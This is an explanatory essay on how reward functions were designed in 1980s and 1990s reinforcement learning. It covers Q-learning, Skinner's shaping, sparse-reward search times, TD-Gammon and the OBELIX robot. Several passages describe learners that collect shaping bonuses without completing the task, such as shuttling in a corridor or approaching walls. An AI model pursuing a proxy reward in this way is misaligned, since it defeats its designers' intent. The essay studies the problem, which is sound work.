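# Reward design in early reinforcement learning: how rewards were chosen in the 1980s and 1990s and why they went wrong

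## Rewards, shaping and what it means for a reward to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Nobody shows the program correct answers. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its later choices accordingly. The designer can specify the task only through the rule that produces the reward, and reward design means writing that rule. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers usually wrote these rules by hand. Many added extra rewards to speed up learning, and in some cases the program learned to collect the extra rewards without completing the task.

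### The parts of the problem

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with a charging dock in square 5. The robot starts in square 1 and moves one square left or right at each step. (Moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is.) The robot's square is the state, and the two moves are its actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always move right". The reward function, which early papers also call the reinforcement function, gives the robot a number after each step. Here it gives 1 for the step that reaches the dock, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step.

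The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always moves right has a return of 1 from square 4, 0.9 from square 3, 0.81 from square 2 and 0.729 from square 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is an average over chance because in most problems the outcome of an action is partly random. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to move right everywhere.

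Real problems have the same parts, but each part is more detailed. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters describe a robot arm that learns to return a table tennis ball. The state includes the position and speed of the ball and the robot's joints, and the actions are motor commands. The reward could combine successful hits with a secondary criterion such as energy use.

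The discount factor, γ, is part of what the designer asks for. Suppose that a weaker charger, with a reward of 0.5, stands in square 1 and that the robot starts in square 2. With γ = 0.9, the trip to the good dock has a return of 0.81 and is the better choice. With γ = 0.6, the same trip has a return of 0.36, and the optimal policy is to turn left and go to the weak charger. Kober and colleagues note that designers have to tune γ by hand and that it often changes the form of the best solution.

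The reward hypothesis is the assumption that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, trace this formulation to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that some reward function fits a given goal, and a designer may still write down a different one.

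### Q-learning and the assignment of credit

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and several of the early robot experiments used it. For each state x and action a, the learner keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return that it would get by taking a in x and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step it knows the reward r that it received and the state y in which it arrived, and it changes one estimate:

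Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) ]

In words, the learner keeps part of its old estimate and mixes in a share α, the learning rate, of a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state, according to the learner's current estimates.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values for an optimal policy. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, so that for each entry their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could do with less under the theorem's assumptions about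 chance. The resulting policy is optimal for whatever reward function the designer supplied, even a bad one. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of endless experience, and a robot whose battery lasts an afternoon gets far too little experience to approach that limit.

The corridor example shows how slowly the estimates can change. If every estimate starts at zero and α is one half, nothing changes during the first run until the robot steps into the dock, when the estimate for "right from square 4" rises to 0.5. If the robot walks straight to the dock on its second run, the estimate for "right from square 3" rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 times 0.5. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per run in this way, so the estimate for "right from square 1" stays at zero until the fourth run.

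This is a small case of the temporal credit assignment problem, in which the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it perhaps the biggest challenge of the field and gives the example of backgammon with a reward of one for a win and zero otherwise. A player makes many moves before the result, some good and some poor, and the final reward does not show which were which. As the delay between a decision and its reward grows, the number of situations that may follow the decision can grow exponentially, and so can the number of games the learner needs for a reliable estimate.

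A rare reward causes trouble even earlier, because the learner has to come across it once before there is any credit to assign. With all estimates at zero, the corridor robot has no reason to prefer either direction. If it moves at random, it needs 20 steps on average to reach the dock for the first time. In a corridor of 50 squares, it needs 2,450. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) distinguish two difficulties with delayed reward, finding a first solution and then converging on the best one. In a simulation, more computer time can overcome both. On a physical robot, every trial is slow and expensive, which is why, according to Kober and colleagues, roboticists need rewards that guide the learner quickly to success.

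### Skinner's shaping

Animal trainers have a similar problem with delay. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner told readers of *Scientific American* that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect of a reward, or "reinforcement", the word he preferred. Food takes too long to deliver, so he suggested using a toy clicker. The trainer repeatedly sounds it and then gives food until the click itself works as a reward, and a click can follow a movement almost at once. The estimate for the next state plays a similar role in Q-learning, where a square from which the robot has reached the dock before begins to count as good in itself.

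A quick signal does not help if the animal never does what the trainer wants. Skinner therefore reinforced successive approximations, behaviour that came nearer and nearer to the target. He wrote that one can shape behaviour this way "almost as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". His example is a dog that learns to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only a turn towards the cupboard, then only a step closer, and finally only movements that bring the nose towards the handle. Skinner estimated that even a beginner could do this in five minutes or less. If the trainer withholds the reward too long at one stage, the dog may lose what it has learned, and the trainer has to go back a stage.

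According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, that article was the first to use the term in print. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, traces the method of successive approximation back to Skinner's 1938 book, but there an apparatus delivered the rewards. Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. Peterson also suspects that Skinner had never trained a dog this way when he told the public how easy it was. In 1952 a reporter from *LOOK* magazine challenged him to do it with a single young Dalmatian, a breed that likes to jump, and Skinner had her running up a wall within twenty minutes.

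### What the word came to cover in machine learning

Skinner's session with the dog combined rewards for partial success, a person who watched and judged each movement, and a standard that rose as the animal improved. Machine learning researchers used these elements separately and called each of them "shaping".

Today, shaping most often means adding extra reward to speed up learning. The designer keeps the task reward, which is meant to represent the goal itself, and adds a shaping reward to it. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, writes the task reward as R and the shaping reward as F, so that the program learns from R + F. He says F should leave the best policy unchanged and make it easier to find. Maja Matarić's 1994 work with groups of foraging robots, which rewarded several goals and measured progress towards them, is an example of this kind of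 shaping.

In other work, shaping meant feedback from a trainer. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained a small mobile robot in the early 1990s and, according to Laud, saw shaping as a way to turn an external trainer's suggestions into a control strategy. The trainer judges what the robot has just done, and may be a person, as in Skinner's laboratory, or a second program that a person has written.

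Shaping can also mean letting the program master a simple version of the problem and then gradually making it harder, without needing extra rewards. Konidaris and Barto list this alongside added rewards among the methods called shaping, and trace it back to work from 1985.

Animal trainers constantly adjust what they reward, without thinking much about it, but designers who borrowed shaping for reinforcement learning often left this out. Once Skinner's dog was facing the cupboard, the trainer stopped rewarding that and rewarded only coming closer. If a designer gives a program a fixed shaping reward, the program can go on collecting the reward for the first approximation for as long as it runs. Parr doubts that it is practical, or even desirable, to keep adjusting a robot's reward function as trainers do with animals.

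### Three faults that look alike

When a learner ends up doing something useless, the temptation is to say that the reward was wrong. That can mean quite different things.

The designer may have rewarded the wrong goal. Skinner's article gives a household example. A busy mother tends not to answer when her child speaks quietly but answers when it shouts, so her attention rewards shouting. In time she gets used to the noise and responds only to louder shouting. The standard rises as it did for the dog, but here nobody intended it. The child has learned well and no extra incentive is to blame, so the only cure is to change what earns the reward. Skinner advises the mother to respond to most requests made in an acceptable voice and never to the annoying ones.

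In other cases the task reward is correct, but adding a shaping reward changes which policy is best. A father promises his daughter a film once the playroom is tidy and, to get her started, adds a sweet for every toy that goes into the box. She puts a toy in, takes it out and puts it in again. The film is still a reward for what he wants, but with the sweets added, her best policy is to keep moving toys in and out of the box.

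Suppose the robot in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.2 for every step to the right, with γ = 0.9. From square 4 it can step into the dock for a return of 1.2, or shuttle between squares 4 and 3 forever, collecting the bonus on every second step, for a return of about 0.95. Docking is still better. If the bonus is raised to 0.3, docking gives 1.3 and shuttling gives about 1.42, so the optimal policy never reaches the dock. If the bonus stays at 0.2 but γ is raised to 0.99, shuttling is worth almost 10. We therefore cannot tell whether a bonus is harmless by looking at the bonus alone. The standard example of a harmful bonus is from 1998, when a simulated bicycle rode in circles. A 1999 theorem showed that one kind of added reward, built from potential functions, avoids this problem.

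Finally, a reward may be correct but the learner unable to learn from it in the time available. A combination lock with four dials opens for one setting in 10,000. Rewarding only the opening of the lock matches the goal exactly, but a search through the settings takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 40 attempts would always be enough. Parr observes more generally that a teacher who rewards only the finished performance of a complicated task may never get to give a reward. *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports that most practical methods still need a great deal of reward engineering to solve hard tasks.

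A reward function is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour the designer wanted. The mother's attention and the father's sweets are misspecified rewards in this sense, but the lock and the long corridor with its single reward at the dock are not.

In practice, these faults are hard to tell apart by watching the learner. A robot that wanders up and down a corridor may have found the best policy for a bad reward function, or it may have learned nothing yet. If the problem is small enough, the designer can calculate the optimal policy exactly. If that policy produces the wanted behaviour, the fault is in the learning. If it does not, the designer can remove the shaping reward and calculate again, and if the new optimal policy produces the wanted behaviour, the shaping reward was at fault. Early robot experiments rarely allowed such a calculation. A rougher test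 is to run the learner for longer. More experience tends to help if the reward is correct but rare, but if the reward is misspecified, the learner only becomes more reliable at the wrong behaviour.

Whether a reward term is part of the task or shaping depends on what the designer intended, so it cannot be determined from the formula alone. The energy penalty for the table tennis robot is part of the task if its owner cares about the electricity bill, and shaping if it is there only to discourage wild swings early in training. The program receives a single number in either case. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a published reward function was misspecified, even with every coefficient in print, unless its designers also wrote down what they wanted the learner to do.

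## Rewards only for success or failure, and why they taught slowly

The simplest way to keep a reward function close to the designer's intention is to reward only the outcome. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, notes that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as winning a game or making a profit. Many early reinforcement learning programs used such rewards. A designer is unlikely to get this kind of reward wrong, but a program may need a very long time to learn from it.

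### Checkers, credit and boxes

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 scored each position with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights as it played. According to Sutton (1988), it compared the scores of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier score, which makes it the earliest well-known example of temporal-difference learning. The program received no reward for winning. Instead, Samuel fixed the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces, and let the other weights adapt to it. Without a fixed weight, the program could have made its scores consistent by giving every position the same score, which would not have helped it choose moves.

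Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961. Seven years later, Donald Michie and Roger Chambers tried to solve it directly in a control task, where a program had to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was that the pole had fallen or the cart had hit the end of its track. Michie and Chambers divided the possible situations into regions called boxes and named their program BOXES. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push in each direction, and it preferred the direction with the longer time. After 600 trials it could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps. However, BOXES updated its records only when a trial ended, so it learned nothing during a long trial.

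### The pole balancer of 1983

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) returned to the cart and pole with a program that could learn before a trial ended. The simulated track was 4.8 metres long, and every fiftieth of a second the program pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only information about the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed was which of 162 boxes, or combinations of ranges, they fell into. The reward was −1 when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart reached an end of the track, and 0 at every other step.

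This reward function gives no reward for keeping the pole upright, so the preference for balancing comes from the discount factor, which was 0.95. A pole that falls on the tenth step gives a return of −0.63, and one that falls on the hundredth step gives −0.006. The best policy therefore postpones the fall as long as possible. Without discounting, every policy that eventually dropped the pole would have a return of −1, however long the trial lasted.

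The learner had two parts. One part, the critic, kept a prediction p(x) of the return from each box x. The other part, which researchers now call the actor, chose the pushes. After a step from box x to box y with reward r, the critic computed an internal reward

r̂ = r + γ p(y) − p(x)

and both parts learned from r̂ instead of r.

Suppose that all predictions start at 0 and that the pole falls from box x. The prediction after a failure counts as 0, so r̂ is −1, and with a learning rate of one half p(x) drops to −0.5. On a later trial the cart enters box x from a neighbouring box w. The task reward is 0, but r̂ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475, so the critic penalises the push into x while the pole is still standing. If the next push takes the cart from x to a box with a prediction of 0, then r̂ = 0 + 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, and the critic rewards that push. The critic therefore gives both positive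 and negative feedback within a trial, even though the task reward is never positive.

The actor kept one weight for each box. A positive weight made a push to the right more likely, and a negative weight a push to the left. Each box also had a trace, a number that recorded the direction of recent pushes there and shrank by a tenth at every step. After each step, the actor multiplied r̂ by each box's trace and a learning rate, and added the result to that box's weight. A surprise therefore changed the weights behind the last couple of dozen pushes, with the largest changes for the latest ones.

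The critic learned these intermediate rewards from the failures, so they came from the task reward and the learner's experience, not from a designer. The 1999 theorem deals with added rewards of almost the same form, except that the designer supplies the function that the critic had to learn.

The program balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or twenty minutes of simulated time, within 100 trials. It learned much faster than BOXES, although the two simulations differed in detail. The boxes themselves also helped, because the designers had used them to specify in advance which situations the program could treat as the same. Anderson later replaced the boxes with neural networks that took continuous measurements, and his program needed around 8,000 trials on average. The failure signal was as sparse as before, so the program learned more slowly because it represented its situation differently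 and had more to learn.

Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tried the 1983 controller on a physical pole, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. The controller improved as it learned. They describe balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall, which matches how the reward was defined.

A penalty for failure gives the learner frequent feedback early on, when it most needs information. A beginner drops the pole within about a second, so the first hundred trials produce a hundred penalties. Failures become rare only once the learner is good. Rewards for success are rare at first and become more common as the learner improves, so a beginner may take thousands of steps without receiving one.

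### Mazes with a reward at the goal

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) uses a reward of this second kind in its mazes. The paper presents Dyna, a design in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and practises on it between real steps. The main maze is a grid of 6 by 9 squares with some barriers, and the program can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step. After reaching the goal, it returns to the same starting square.

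Without practice on the model, this program works like the 1983 pole balancer. As in the five-square corridor, it learns one more step per trial, so halfway through the second trial it still wanders everywhere except on the last move before the goal. Sutton found that with the same reward function but 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, the program generally took the shortest path by its fourth trip. Practice quickly spread the effect of one success over the whole maze, but only after the program had reached the goal once, so on the first trial the program with practice also learned only one step.

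Sutton also changed the maze after 1,000 steps of learning, blocking the short path and opening a longer one. The version of Dyna with a 1983-style critic then collected almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps he measured. The goal-only reward gives little help because bumping into the new barrier has a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step on a successful trip.

Two other versions, based on Q-learning, did find the new path. One of them also had an exploration bonus. Sutton replaced the reward r in its update with r + f√n, where n is the number of steps since the program last tried that action in that square and f is a small constant. When a shortcut opened in another maze after 3,000 steps, only the program with the bonus found it. But the bonus also made the program keep returning to actions it hadn't tried for a long time, and Sutton notes that in a maze that never changes it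 would eventually collect less reward than the same program without the bonus.

### How long the first success can take

In the previous section's corridor, a wrong move set the robot back only one square. With 20 squares, a robot that moves at random needs 380 steps on average to reach the dock. A harder corridor has n cells, and one action moves the learner forward while the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the goal, just beyond the last cell, so the learner has to choose the forward action n times in a row to get it.

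Let E(n) be the average number of steps that a random learner needs. To get through n cells, it first has to get through n − 1 of them, which takes E(n − 1) steps on average, and then take one more step. Half of the time that step is wrong and everything starts again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½ E(n), or E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2. With E(1) = 2, this gives

E(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2

For 10 cells the average is 2,046 steps, and for 20 cells it is 2,097,150. A robot that took one step per second would need about 24 days to first reach the goal in the longer corridor.

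Whitehead (1991) proved a general result of this kind for Q-learning. He assumed that actions have no random effects and can all be reversed, that the only reward is 1 for entering the goal, and that all estimates start at zero. He also assumed that in every state, a fixed number of actions lead one step closer to the goal and a fixed number lead one step further away, up to a maximum distance k. Until its first success, the learner's search is therefore a random walk, like that of the robot in the five-square corridor.

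The length of this walk depends on P₊, the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance. The expected time grows in proportion to k if P₊ is one half, and exponentially with k if P₊ is larger. Suppose the learner starts 10 steps from the goal, no state is more than 50 steps away, and every action changes the distance except where the boundary prevents it. With P₊ = 0.5, a direct calculation gives an average of 910 steps to the goal. With P₊ = 0.55, the average is about 1.08 million.

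Whitehead thought many interesting problems have a P₊ above one half. His example is a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Few moves bring the engine nearer to completion, and many are useless or undo earlier work. He conceded that such problems lack the regular structure his theorem requires, but he expected its conclusion to hold for any method that relies on unbiased search to find its first solution.

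One of his remedies was a second source of reward, an external critic that occasionally rewards an optimal action or punishes one that is not optimal. Unlike the critic of 1983, this one already knows the task. The learner keeps the critic's rewards in a separate table, so only the task reward affects its estimates of return. It adds this table to those estimates when it chooses an action, and gradually forgets advice that the critic does not repeat. Whitehead proved that the search time then grows at most linearly with the number of states, even if the critic comments infrequently. His proof requires a critic that is always right, and he warned that poor feedback would bias the learner towards the wrong actions.

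### A cost for every step

Earlier work had concluded that learning without prior knowledge took exponentially long in such problems unless designers extended the learning method. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons proved that a small change in how the designer represents the task or sets the initial values is enough to avoid this. The learner doesn't need an outside critic, a model or a hint about where the goal lies.

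In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) change the reward from 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere to −1 for every action until the learner reaches the goal. The learner's estimates still start at zero. If actions have no random effects, the best policy under both rewards is to take the shortest path to the goal.

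The goal reward and the step penalty affect learning differently even before the first success. One example is the corridor that sends the learner back to the start, with no discounting, a learning rate of 1 and a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Under the goal reward, an action that has led nowhere keeps an estimate of 0, the same as an untried action. Under the penalty of −1 per step, its estimate falls to −1 or lower, so the learner tries the untried action next. It therefore searches systematically without being programmed to explore.

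The learner must reach the goal within 3n(n + 1)/2 + n steps, however it breaks ties. The proof relies on the fact that no estimate can fall below its true value. The true values are −(n + 1) for the backward action, which leads back to the start, and between −1 and −n for the forward action. Over the whole corridor they add up to −3n(n + 1)/2. The sum of all estimates minus the best estimate in the learner's current cell therefore starts at 0 and cannot fall below −3n(n + 1)/2, and almost every step lowers it by exactly 1. The exceptions are at most n steps on which the learner chooses the backward action in the first cell and stays where it is, which add the extra n to the limit.

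| Cells in the corridor | Goal reward, estimates start at 0: average steps to first success | Cost of 1 per step, estimates start at 0: most steps possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 50 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 175 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 650 |

The same reasoning applies to any problem without random effects in which the learner can reach the goal from any state it gets into. The number of steps before the first success is then at most a constant times the number of state-action pairs times the number of states. If no two actions in a state have the same result, the number of steps is at most on the order of the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons prove tight bounds for Q-learning and a related algorithm, and show how the bounds improve when the learner has a model of its actions or already knows the layout of the problem.

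The designer can also keep the goal reward and change the initial values. If every estimate starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, the first try of an action that does not reach the goal lowers its estimate to 0.9, so untried actions again look better. In both versions the estimates start at or above their true values, and experience lowers them. The exponential result depends on combining a goal reward with initial estimates of zero, which are too low when all the true values are positive. Judging how fast an agent could learn from a published reward function therefore requires knowing the initial values as well.

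Replacing a goal reward with a penalty for each step can change which policy is best if chance affects the outcome. Suppose one route to the goal always takes 10 steps and another takes either 1 step or 21 steps with equal probability. With a step penalty, the first route is better because it averages 10 steps and the second averages 11. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the second is better because its expected return is about 0.56, against 0.39 for the first. A step penalty also suits only tasks that end in success. If the pole balancer were penalised 1 for every step and nothing for a fall, its best policy would be to drop the pole as quickly as possible.

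### Why backgammon was different

Laud's example of a hard credit assignment problem is backgammon, which has more than 10^20 possible positions. Yet *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that reached the level of the best human players after learning from the results of games against itself. Tesauro had been developing versions of the program since the early 1990s.

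TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes a position as its input and estimates the chances of four outcomes, an ordinary win or a double-value win for either side. It rates every legal move by the position that follows and plays the best one for whichever side is to move. After each move, it changes its weights w by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Here Y(t) is the estimate at time t, and the sum runs over all positions k up to t. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how the estimate for position k would change with each weight. The number λ, between 0 and 1, works like the fading trace in the pole balancer, so earlier positions receive smaller corrections. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). The bracketed term is the critic's formula from 1983 without discounting and with a reward of 0 for every move before the last.

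The network started with random weights, so at first it played at random. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, whereas games between people usually last 50 or 60. During the first few thousand games it still learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces and protect its own. Tesauro gave one version only the number of pieces at each location. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989.

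When he added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, the program became much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. A later version lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie.

Part of the explanation is that backgammon ends even when both sides play badly. Pieces move only forwards unless the opponent hits them, and the dice break up repetitions. Tesauro points out that without dice, two random players might repeat the same cycle of moves forever, and the network would then never receive its reward. In Whitehead's corridors and engines, random actions tend to lead away from the only reward, whereas in backgammon they eventually lead to a result. Every finished game also has a winner and a loser, so even the first random game contains information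 about both.

The dice in backgammon also help with exploration by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays against itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a poor strategy that works against its equally poor opponent. The dice also make the value of a position change gradually, since moving one piece usually alters the chance of winning only a little. A neural network can learn such a smooth function more easily than the sharp distinctions of chess.

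Tesauro also found that the network learned simple rules first. Rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" need only a weighted sum of the inputs, and a network that has learned just these already plays better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro's network could then refine its play from games that resembled sensible backgammon. A maze with one goal has no comparable intermediate stage, because a learner that has not yet found the goal has no partly correct estimates to build on.

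Rewarding only the result also kept experts' mistakes out of the goal. For about 30 years, nearly all strong players answered certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to an exposed but promising point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, top players tried it with success, and the old move almost vanished from tournaments. If Tesauro had added a bonus for the moves experts recommended in 1990, he would have rewarded the weaker opening. The expert features in the later versions carried less risk because they were inputs, and a network can learn to give a misleading input little weight. It has no such protection against a misleading reward, because the reward defines what it is trained to achieve.

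Tesauro doubted that the success would transfer easily. He expected games without dice to need artificial randomness, and he expected simple weighted sums to be less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on its neighbours. He also pointed out that a program can simulate a board game exactly and play as many games as it likes, which may not be possible in robot control or financial trading. At one minute per attempt, a physical robot would need 139 days of continuous running to make 200,000 attempts. Maja Matarić, who trained physical robots, later criticised minimal rewards because they make no use of what the designer already knows about the task.

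## The first robots with hand-written intermediate rewards, 1990 to 1992

Around 1990, researchers training physical robots could count on only a few thousand steps of experience. A reward given only at the end of a task came too rarely for a robot to learn from it in that time. Researchers therefore used their knowledge of the task to choose earlier events that usually lead to success, such as moving forward or touching an object, and rewarded those. This gave the robots much more feedback, but they could also receive these rewards without getting any closer to what their designers wanted.

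### A robot with six legs

*Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) described a six-legged robot that learned to walk forward. The robot was controlled by behaviours, small programs that each carry out one task. MIT's Mobile Robot group had built robots this way since 1985, instead of using separate components for perception, modelling and planning. The designers wrote the behaviours, and the robot had to learn when each one should be active.

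The robot received negative feedback when its belly touched the ground and positive feedback when a wheel trailing behind it measured forward movement. Each behaviour learned the conditions in which activating it was most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback.

Neither signal alone would have been enough to teach the robot to walk. It could avoid the penalty for letting its belly touch the ground by standing still, or earn the reward for progress by dragging itself along, which still turns the wheel. Even together, the two signals define walking only loosely. The wheel measures the distance it has rolled, so the robot would earn as much by walking in a circle as by walking across the room.

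This feedback arrived at every step, so the robot did not have to work out which of its earlier actions deserved credit. That made the problem much easier than the mazes and corridors in the previous section, but the same algorithm did not work for every robot. For *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor built the robot but ran out of time to test the algorithm on it, and used a simulation instead. The simulated robot could not learn to coordinate its legs well enough to never fall over, probably partly because it had only four. A slow-moving robot needs at least three feet on the ground to stay upright. With six legs it can lift three at a time, but with four it can lift only one, and it also has to keep its weight over the other three.

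### OBELIX and its three reward functions

In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell at IBM reported experiments with a robot that had to push boxes across a cluttered laboratory. The robot, OBELIX, was round, about 12 inches across, and moved on three wheels. At each step it chose one of five actions, which were to go forward or to turn left or right on the spot by 22 or 45 degrees. The boxes were empty cardboard cartons of about a cubic foot.

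OBELIX sensed its surroundings through 18 bits. Sixteen came from eight sonar units, four pointing forwards and two to each side. Each unit had a near bit for objects 9 to 18 inches away and a far bit for objects 18 to 30 inches away. The other two were a bump bit and a stuck bit. The bump bit came from an infrared detector and turned on when something was right against the front of the robot. The stuck bit turned on when the motor current for forward motion exceeded a threshold, as it does when a robot pushes against something that will not move.

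Eighteen bits allow 262,144 states. With five actions, a complete table for Q-learning has 1,310,720 entries, and a run of 2,000 steps can visit at most 0.15 per cent of them. Mahadevan and Connell therefore used two methods that also applied each experience to similar states. One measured similarity by the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two states differ, but gave some bits more weight so that the robot never treated a state in which it was stuck as similar to one in which it was not. The other, statistical clustering, grouped states with similar bits and similar estimates of return. With both methods, the robot chose the action with the highest estimate on 90 per cent of its steps and a random action on the rest.

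Mahadevan and Connell first tried to teach the whole task with one reward function. The robot received 1 when it was pushing a box and 0 otherwise. It counted as pushing if the bump bit was on in two successive states while the robot went forward, and the robot was not stuck in the second state. This attempt failed. They explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* that learning is slow because rewards are infrequent.

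They then split the task into finding a box, pushing it and getting free when stuck. A separate module learned each part with its own reward function. The designers decided in advance when each module could act and which one took priority. This layered arrangement, in which higher modules can override lower ones, is called a subsumption architecture.

| Module | When it controls the robot | Positive reward | Negative reward |
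|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Whenever neither of the other modules applies | +3 if the robot goes forward and the near bits of the central front sonars turn on | −1 if these bits are off |
| Pusher | While the robot is pushing a box and for 5 steps after it loses contact, unless the unwedger applies | +1 if the robot is still in contact and going forward | −3 if the robot loses contact |
| Unwedger | While the robot is stalled and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 if the robot is no longer stalled and can go forward again | −3 if the robot is still stalled |

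The finder's reward is 0 in all other cases. For the finder, it is enough if any one of the central front sonars detects something at close range.

The pusher has the most delicate task. A box rotates unless the robot pushes through its centre of drag, so the robot has to notice when the box turns to one side and then turn to keep it in front. The reward function contains none of this knowledge, but it penalizes losing the box. If the robot pushes for n steps and then loses contact, the pusher's undiscounted rewards add up to n − 3, so a push has to last more than three steps to earn a positive total.

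The extra five steps in the table matter as much as the numbers. Without them, the pusher would stop the moment it lost the box and have no chance to turn back and recover it. The extra steps also act as a simple memory. A robot that has just lost a box may have the same sensor readings as one that has not touched a box for minutes, but the pusher still controls the first robot, while the finder controls the second.

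### What the robot learned in 2,000 steps

For each module, Mahadevan and Connell compared the two learning methods with a program they had written by hand and with random actions. By the end of the run, the learned modules did nearly as well as the hand-written programs, and sometimes better. Both methods improved steadily at finding boxes and did much better than random actions, but they did not match the hand-written program.

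With clustering, the finder's average reward at the end was 0.16 per step. Its reward on any step could only be 3, 0 or −1, so it received the 3 on somewhere between 5 per cent of steps, if it never received −1, and 29 per cent, if it received −1 on all the remaining steps.

The single reward was much rarer. Mahadevan and Connell counted the steps on which the robot was actually pushing a box, and these are also the steps on which the learner with a single reward received it:

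| Learning method | Steps of pushing with three modules | Steps of pushing with a single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 72 | 35 |
| Hamming distance | 65 | 27 |

With clustering, the single learner received a reward about once every 57 steps. With either method, the three modules pushed boxes for at least twice as many steps as the single learner. Even so, 72 steps are only 3.6 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell admitted that the numbers were low and partly blamed the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar.

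The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the rewards, because the robot with three modules also had a built-in order of priority, rules about when each module applied and a five-step memory. The learner with a single reward had none of these. Two more experiments would have separated the effects. One would give a single learner the sum of all three rewards, which is close to what Maja Matarić later called a heterogeneous reward function. The other would keep the modules but reward all three only for pushing. Mahadevan and Connell acknowledged that they had compared their design only with a simple single learner, and that other modular designs might work as well.

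Mahadevan and Connell explained that random actions did well at unwedging because a robot stuck against an obstacle will soon free itself if it thrashes around. Four of its five actions are turns, and the reward requires only that it can go forward again, in any direction. OBELIX easily learned to turn when it was stuck, but did not readily learn to turn in the right direction or by the right amount. A module that scores well on this reward may therefore have learned very little, and only the comparison with random actions shows this.

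### What the finder's reward left out

Mahadevan and Connell said that the robot had to tell boxes from walls and other obstacles, but the finder's reward does not require this. The near bit of a front sonar turns on for a wall as well as for a box, and the finder receives a reward of 3 in either case. This conclusion comes from analyzing the reward function. The paper does not report that OBELIX learned to approach walls for the reward.

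Suppose there is no box in the room. The finder drives towards a wall and receives its reward. The robot hits the wall and stalls, the unwedger turns it until it can move again, and after five more steps the finder is back in control. It can then turn to the wall and collect another reward. The robot could repeat this for the whole run without touching a box.

The unwedger receives −3 for each step on which the robot remains stalled against the wall, but the finder learns only from its own rewards, so its estimate of how good it is to approach a wall stays high. If one learner received the sum of the three rewards, the punishment for stalling would lower its estimate for the steps that led to the wall. A learner given only the single reward for pushing would also come to prefer boxes with enough experience, as far as its sensors could distinguish them from walls, because approaching a wall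 is never followed by a push.

Separate rewards therefore both speed up learning and create this risk, because the finder is rewarded for an approach without waiting for a push, and so never learns whether the approach led to one.

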